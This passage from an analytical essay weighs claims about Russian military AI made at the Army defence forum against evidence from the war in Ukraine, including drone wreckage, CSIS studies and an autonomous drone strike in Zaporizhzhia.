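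Kyiv Post checked another exhibit, the Quadriga, against a photograph. Its maker presented the uncrewed ground vehicle, which has a 120 mm mortar, as autonomous. Kyiv Post noticed a seat on one side and no sign of an automatic loader, and concluded that the vehicle merely carried the mortar and a person would have to fire it. The vehicle might still drive itself, but a photograph can't show that. Kyiv Post also doubted that most of the equipment on display would reach Russian troops soon. As a Ukrainian newspaper, it has an obvious interest in playing down Russian weapons, but readers can check the photograph for the seat themselves.

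In a less boastful but more informative remark, Yelistratov said that jamming sometimes made remote-controlled systems ineffective, so engineers were using AI to let the systems operate on their own. He was admitting a weakness in existing Russian robots and giving a practical reason for wanting autonomy. He also said that his ministry was working on ways to counter Ukraine's uncrewed boats, according to the Russian Ministry of Defence's *Russian Defence Ministry works on counteracting intellectual systems* (2024).

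His best-known claim was that Russian AI was ahead of foreign work. In www1.ru's report *Некоторые технологии ИИ в России опережают зарубежные аналоги*, he said that Russian technologies were ahead "in some aspects" and acknowledged that the industry was in a difficult technological state. Fox News quoted him as saying that Russia was "ahead of our foreign partners" and treated this as a claim about the whole AI race. It also called him a general and the head of the Kremlin's AI development. The Russian Ministry of Defence's own statement, *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024), calls him a colonel in charge of one directorate.

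Fox's expert was Rebekah Koffler, a former US Defense Intelligence Agency officer who wrote *Putin's Playbook*. She thought it "highly unlikely" that Russia was ahead of the United States. Her main argument was that Washington had concentrated on the technology, while Moscow had also looked for ways to use AI in psychological warfare, such as spreading disinformation faster. This describes a difference in priorities but does not show that Russia was behind. Koffler allowed that Moscow might be ahead in "decision-making technologies", but then repeated her doubt that it was ahead in any aspect of AI, and the two statements are hard to reconcile.

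The article also compared the roughly $54 million for AI in Russia's 2024 federal budget with the $1.8 billion in the American defence budgets for 2024 and 2025. This comparison was the reporter's, not Koffler's. The figures are not directly comparable, because the American one covers two years and the Russian one may exclude secret military work. Even half the American sum is about 17 times the Russian figure, so the gap is probably real, though its size is unclear.

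Other sources gave better reasons for doubt. Koffler had earlier told Fox News that intelligence analysis suggested the Russian military had not yet managed to put AI-enabled combat into operation. *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2024), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, argued that the war had driven out much of Russia's technical talent and that sanctions had caused a hardware shortage. Both problems would affect military as well as civilian developers.

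Koffler also thought that Russia was probably "close" to China, but the evidence from civilian AI contradicts this. Another opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2024) cited a ranking of chatbots working in Russian, in which one Chinese company's model came sixth and another's sixteenth. The writer inferred that both were ahead of GigaChat, a leading Russian model. In March 2025, *While the US and China compete for AI dominance*, a news item from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, noted that a newer GigaChat still trailed American and Chinese models. A country can be weak at chatbots and competent at weapons, but both draw on the same supply of engineers and chips.

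Koffler was very probably right that Russia did not lead the United States. That does not refute the narrower claim in the Russian report, which nobody could test as stated because Yelistratov never said which technologies were ahead or whose they were ahead of.

### The cancellation

The ministry had cut Army-2024 from a week to three days, to focus on business and the needs of the war, and it planned to admit only specialists to Army-2025, from 11 to 14 August. In mid-July 2025 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the ministry had cancelled the 2025 forum. The business daily *Kommersant* confirmed the report through sources in the arms industry, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Quietly Cancels Flagship Arms Expo* (2025). The event disappeared from Patriot Park's calendar without explanation, although the organisers had said that more than 800 companies had reserved space. The forum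 had gone ahead even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A few days later the organisers said they had only postponed the forum, according to TASS's *Russia's Army-2025 event rescheduled for a later time* (2025). They did not hold it that year.

Ukrainian media suggested that Russia feared a drone attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia abruptly calls off key military event Army-2025* (2025) credits the idea to the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, and NV's *Russia cancels annual military exhibit* credits it to "some analysts", so the reports may all repeat one guess. The guess is reasonable, since NV noted that a Ukrainian drone had hit a pavilion at Patriot Park in May. A year later, The Moscow Times' *Russian Combat Drone Forum Postponed Over Fears of Ukrainian Attack* (2026) reported that the organisers of a smaller meeting for Russian drone operators had postponed it, openly citing intelligence about a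 planned Ukrainian attack.

The government's plans do not fit this explanation so well. Two days before the news in *Izvestia*, Interfax's *Govt approves list of int'l defense exhibitions in Russia for 2026-2027* (2025) reported that the next Army forum on the official list was in 2027. The list for 2026 included a different exhibition, of products from leading arms companies, also in Kubinka. Kubinka would be a strange choice if drones were the only concern. The ministry may also have decided that a large public show was no longer worth the effort during a war, which would fit the cuts it had already made. No official has confirmed either explanation.

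On 12 November 2026 the government dropped Army-2027, which was due in Kubinka in August 2027, so 2027 will be the third year in a row without the forum, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти третий год подряд не будут проводить ключевую выставку российских вооружений* (2026). The order also removed a helicopter show from the exhibition plan, according to Shafirko (2026), who quoted it for the state broadcaster Vesti in *Форум "Армия-2027" исключен из плана выставок в России*. The quoted passage gives no reason and does not mention the other Kubinka exhibition, which the government had also planned for 2027.

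## Forum claims compared with evidence from the war

### The case against the forum as evidence

Sceptics discount the Army forum because exhibitors gain from exaggeration, outsiders can't test their claims, and the ministry chooses what visitors see.

The drone maker Kronstadt had a clear motive to exaggerate, since it depended heavily on government contracts. According to CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the company said in 2021 that its Grom combat drone would lead a swarm of up to ten small drones, which would divide tasks in flight and stand in for one another. Two years later it announced a partnership with another drone manufacturer to develop swarm software, which CSIS took as a sign that its own attempt had failed. The Ukrainian soldiers CSIS spoke to could not confirm that Russia had ever used such a swarm.

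*Army 2021* (Novichkov, 2021) reports that Kronstadt's officials said at Army-2021 that Grom could operate out to 800 kilometres with two anti-radar missiles. An exact figure like this can make a claim sound tested, but the exhibit was a full-scale mock-up and the company was only starting on the final design a year later, so the 800 kilometres must have been a calculation.

Autonomy is harder to check than range, even after a weapon has been used in combat, so a display at the forum in Kubinka can hardly establish it. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, gave an example in an early 2023 article for the Network for Strategic Analysis. A 2021 UN report described Kargu-2 loitering munitions attacking targets in Libya without needing a data link to an operator, and experts were still debating what that meant.

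Because the ministry controls the show, it can mislead visitors by displaying a weak system or holding back a good one. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also from 2026, found that Russian military innovation rarely follows large public presentations. Developers more often work away from public view, try a system in combat and change it there.

An exhibit claim can be true despite these reasons to distrust it. Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Unveils Lancet-E System at Army 2024* (2024) announced an export version of the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russian troops had been using in Ukraine since at least early 2023. Only evidence from Ukraine could have shown that a visitor who dismissed every exhibit was wrong about the Lancet.

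### Nadibaidze and Zysk on the first year of the war

Nadibaidze argued more broadly that the invasion exposed a gap between Russia's story of military modernisation and its largely "low-tech" forces. In May 2021 Shoigu had said that Russia was starting serial production of robots that could fight on their own. She found little sign of them in the first year of the war. According to Russian sources, the KUB loitering munition flew itself to a target that a person had already chosen. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones did not seem to recognise targets.

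Officials kept making such claims anyway. In April 2022 Shoigu said that "AI elements" had helped make Kalibr missiles more efficient. That July, Kalibr missiles killed more than 20 civilians in Vinnytsia. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the space agency, said that the Marker robot would automatically detect Abrams and Leopard tanks, which Ukraine had not yet received. Nadibaidze thought these statements were meant to preserve Russia's image as a great power and to present its strikes as precise and lawful.

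The Russian budget was another reason for pessimism. In *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study for a German research project on defence AI, Zysk (2023) compared two versions of the government's AI roadmap. In 2019 the government estimated it would need 56.8 billion rubles over four years. In December 2022 it planned to spend about 24.6 billion over seven years, roughly three quarters less per year. The comparison covers only civilian spending because military AI spending is secret. Zysk also pointed to corruption, bureaucracy, emigration and the loss of foreign processors, including those from the American chipmaker Nvidia, which had suspended sales to Russia.

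She was very uncertain whether Russia could adopt military AI broadly in the short or medium term, but she did not think its problems justified dismissing its ambitions. The ministry's innovation directorate was overseeing more than 500 projects in September 2022 and planned to complete 222 of them that year. These are official figures, and the number of projects is weak evidence of how many work.

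Nadibaidze's description fits 2022 well. Her forecast that sanctions and emigration would probably widen the gap has held up less well, at least for drones. Zysk made the safer judgement by refusing to rule out progress.

### What exhibits can still reveal

Bendett accepts much of the sceptics' case. In his 2024 paper for CNAS, he wrote that Russian statements about military capabilities often went well beyond reality, and that this was probably true of AI too. He still worked mainly from public statements because they show what the military is debating and what it thinks is important. He concluded that Russia was putting government, academic and industrial resources into AI despite its difficulties, and that Russia would remain a problem for the West even while it lagged behind the United States and China.

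People who followed the forum learned about the new AI department at Russia's defence ministry about seven months before they could read the policy behind it. The ministry adopted a formal concept for developing and using weapons with AI on 26 July 2022, and announced the department three weeks later at Army-2022. The text of the concept became public only in March 2023, at the United Nations.

The forum could also reveal suppliers. At Army-2020 the missile maker KTRV said that it was working on drone weapons with Kronstadt and the aircraft designer Sukhoi, Janes (2020) reported. Small bombs and missiles were on show beside Kronstadt's Orion drone. Three Orions had already gone to the military for evaluation, and Janes described them as capable of combat missions. The ICDS study of February 2021 found no such drone, so the forum was the better guide on this point.

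Analysts have limited access to the budgets, contracts and official plans that would reveal the same priorities as the exhibits without the showmanship. The armament programme and the ministry's 2014 robotics programme are both classified, and Bendett noted that Russia had published less since the invasion. Exhibits become more useful to analysts as other sources become scarcer, though the ministry then also has more reason to manage what they show.

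### Promises and results

Comparing the claims made about individual systems with their record in the war is a fairer test than arguing about the forum in general. The table covers four cases with a reasonably clear outcome.

| System | What its maker showed or announced | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orion drone | Shown with weapons at Army-2020; the ministry ordered more at Army-2022 | In combat use; Ukraine has repeatedly shot it down |
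| Grom combat drone | Mock-up at Army-2021 | Still in development in 2024 |
| Swarm led by Grom | Up to ten small drones sharing tasks, announced in 2021 | No confirmed use |
| Lancet loitering munition | Export version at Army-2024 | About 400 reported launches in September 2025 |

Russia fielded the Orion drone, but the evidence for its AI is much weaker. Kronstadt said in 2021 that the operator's workstation used AI to build a three-dimensional picture of the terrain, including objects the sensors could not see clearly, and that operational Orions already had this feature. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found many commercial American components and no sign of the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. CSIS concluded that the Orion was a conventionally piloted drone with limited automated assistance. That is probably right about the aircraft, but the wreckage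 can't show whether the workstation used AI, because the workstation stays on the ground.

At Army-2024 Kronstadt displayed its Grom combat drone, still a mock-up, with a very different design built for speed rather than stealth. TWZ's *Russia’s Aspirational Grom Combat Drone’s Design Totally Changes, Ditches Stealth For Speed* (2024) called the project "aspirational". By August 2025 industry observers expected Kronstadt to go bankrupt because it had lost a major investor and subcontractors were suing it.

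Two other promises are harder to check. The ministry had said it would begin receiving the Okhotnik combat drone in 2024. None of the four case studies that CSIS chose in 2026 to illustrate Russian drone autonomy is about Okhotnik. This is weak evidence that the drone had not become important, and it does not show that deliveries never began. Zysk listed a robotic vehicle based on the BMP-3, an infantry fighting vehicle, among Russia's AI projects in 2023, but named no unit that used it.

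The orders for Orlan drones at Army-2022 are a weak test, because Russia was already flying the drones over Ukraine. For this small and unrepresentative group of systems, the forum was a much better guide to which aircraft Russia would use than to what their software could do.

### What a forum visitor would have missed

When the full-scale invasion began, the Russian army had too few small drones and no organised training for their operators. Volunteers filled part of the gap. The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded one such group, Project Archangel, in 2022. According to CSIS, it grew from a few drone engineers into a network with training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and trained thousands of people. In August 2025 it began helping the arms maker Kalashnikov choose independent designs for mass production. A visitor who went to the forum to study established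 arms companies could easily have missed the volunteers' part in the war effort.

Volunteers and civilian engineers also built the Molniya, a small winged attack drone made of foam and plywood, and the state later paid for mass production. The simplest version cost about $300, against roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, more than five times the number of Lancets. CSIS says that every mass-produced version has a basic form of AI. The operator locks on to a target, and if jamming cuts the radio link, software follows the target's contrasting shape in the camera image. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. This feature is much more modest than a swarm, but Russia has it on large numbers of drones.

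On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone with more advanced software killed three civilians (a 19-year-old student and two men) at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) described the attack in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report of 24 August. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall instead and exploded.

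The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to the summary of the investigation in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. The module from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone used to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

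Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story, but the reporters saw and photographed modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. The drone's autonomy was also limited, since a person had picked the petrol station and the software picked something to hit there. Because the drone hit a wall, the attack is better evidence that Russia was trying out such weapons than that they worked well.

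Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed people earlier in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

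Rostec sells the Molniya family abroad under the name Lightning and has promoted it at exhibitions. In January 2026, Rostec (2026) announced that it would show three "civilian" models in Abu Dhabi for tasks such as carrying cargo and supporting rescues. According to Militarnyi's *Lightning 13* (2026), it showed a larger model in Minsk in June, and the developers said that Russian forces were using their products. Forum exhibitors had usually overstated their weapons, but the sales material for the Molniya understated it.

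Reports of the Molniya began only in spring 2024, so Army-2024 was the one forum at which its makers could have shown it. It is unclear whether they did. Even if they did, visitors could not have told from its foam body what software it would carry two years later. Anyone searching older forum coverage could also confuse it with the small drones in Kronstadt's planned swarm, which Kronstadt also called Molniya but which have a different origin.

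### Wreckage, documents and interviews

Analysts now have much better sources than exhibition stands. The two CSIS studies draw on Russian policy documents, military standards and journals, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. They also use evidence from wreckage, through Ukrainian military intelligence's public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, which had more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. CSIS picked out 705 drone sensors, processors and memory units that could support AI. More than half came from companies based in the United States and less than 9 percent from Chinese ones. Import replacement was a key topic at Army-2022, but three and a half years later Russian drones still depended on American electronics.

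Comparing wreckage over time can provide better evidence that a drone is autonomous than finding a suitable processor, which CSIS acknowledges isn't proof. The V2U, another small attack drone, still carried a modem for mobile networks when Ukraine intercepted examples in June and July 2025. Those from October and November had no means of outside communication, but had a Jetson Orin and image-recognition software. From this and the drones' behaviour, CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. The first of these drones appeared in wreckage after the last forum had closed, so no forum exhibit could have provided a comparable record.

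Another part of the V2U evidence is weaker. CSIS reports that in May 2025 a group of seven V2U drones left their planned route, circled over a concentration of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. It treats this as autonomous behavior, but the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

Combat video requires the same care, because a hit on a fast target might suggest that AI guided the final approach even if a person was steering. ZALA Aero, the Lancet's maker, credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a person steering.

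Military journals are useful because their contributors write for colleagues and admit problems. CSIS found that Russian specialists rated Russian computer vision at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, and software that analyses text at 1 to 3. Much of the decision support that the ministry had emphasised depends on reading and writing documents, so its stated priority was a poor predictor of where it would succeed first.

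The U.S. Army's short paper *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (December 2025) gives a less favorable assessment of Russia's progress. It lists uses of AI in loitering munitions, reconnaissance, targeting and electronic warfare, and calls the deployment "varied, but insufficient". It says sanctions and the loss of specialists have held Russia back, and that Russian military culture resists innovation from below.

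CSIS and the Army paper disagree about innovation from below, and CSIS has the better evidence. It documents how the state took over and expanded the Molniya drone and volunteer-run drone training, while the Army paper supports its claim with a news article about Russia falling behind in AI. The Army paper also claims, in a caption to a photograph of destroyed Russian equipment in Kyiv in August 2022, that AI enabled "much of it", but gives no evidence.

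The U.S. Army and CSIS also seem to disagree about China. The Army says Russia has relied heavily on China for AI-enabled weapons, while CSIS finds few Chinese parts among the components. Most of this difference comes from whether one looks at who designed a chip or who shipped it, since CSIS itself calls China the main channel through which Western chips reach Russia.

CSIS and the Army paper disagree less about Russia's progress than their wording suggests. CSIS describes independence in narrow tasks at the front, not autonomy throughout the Russian army, and the Army paper was comparing Russia's progress with its leaders' ambitions. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, goes further, saying that Russia is becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war. One strike that hit a wall is weak evidence for that claim.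 In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their own forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.
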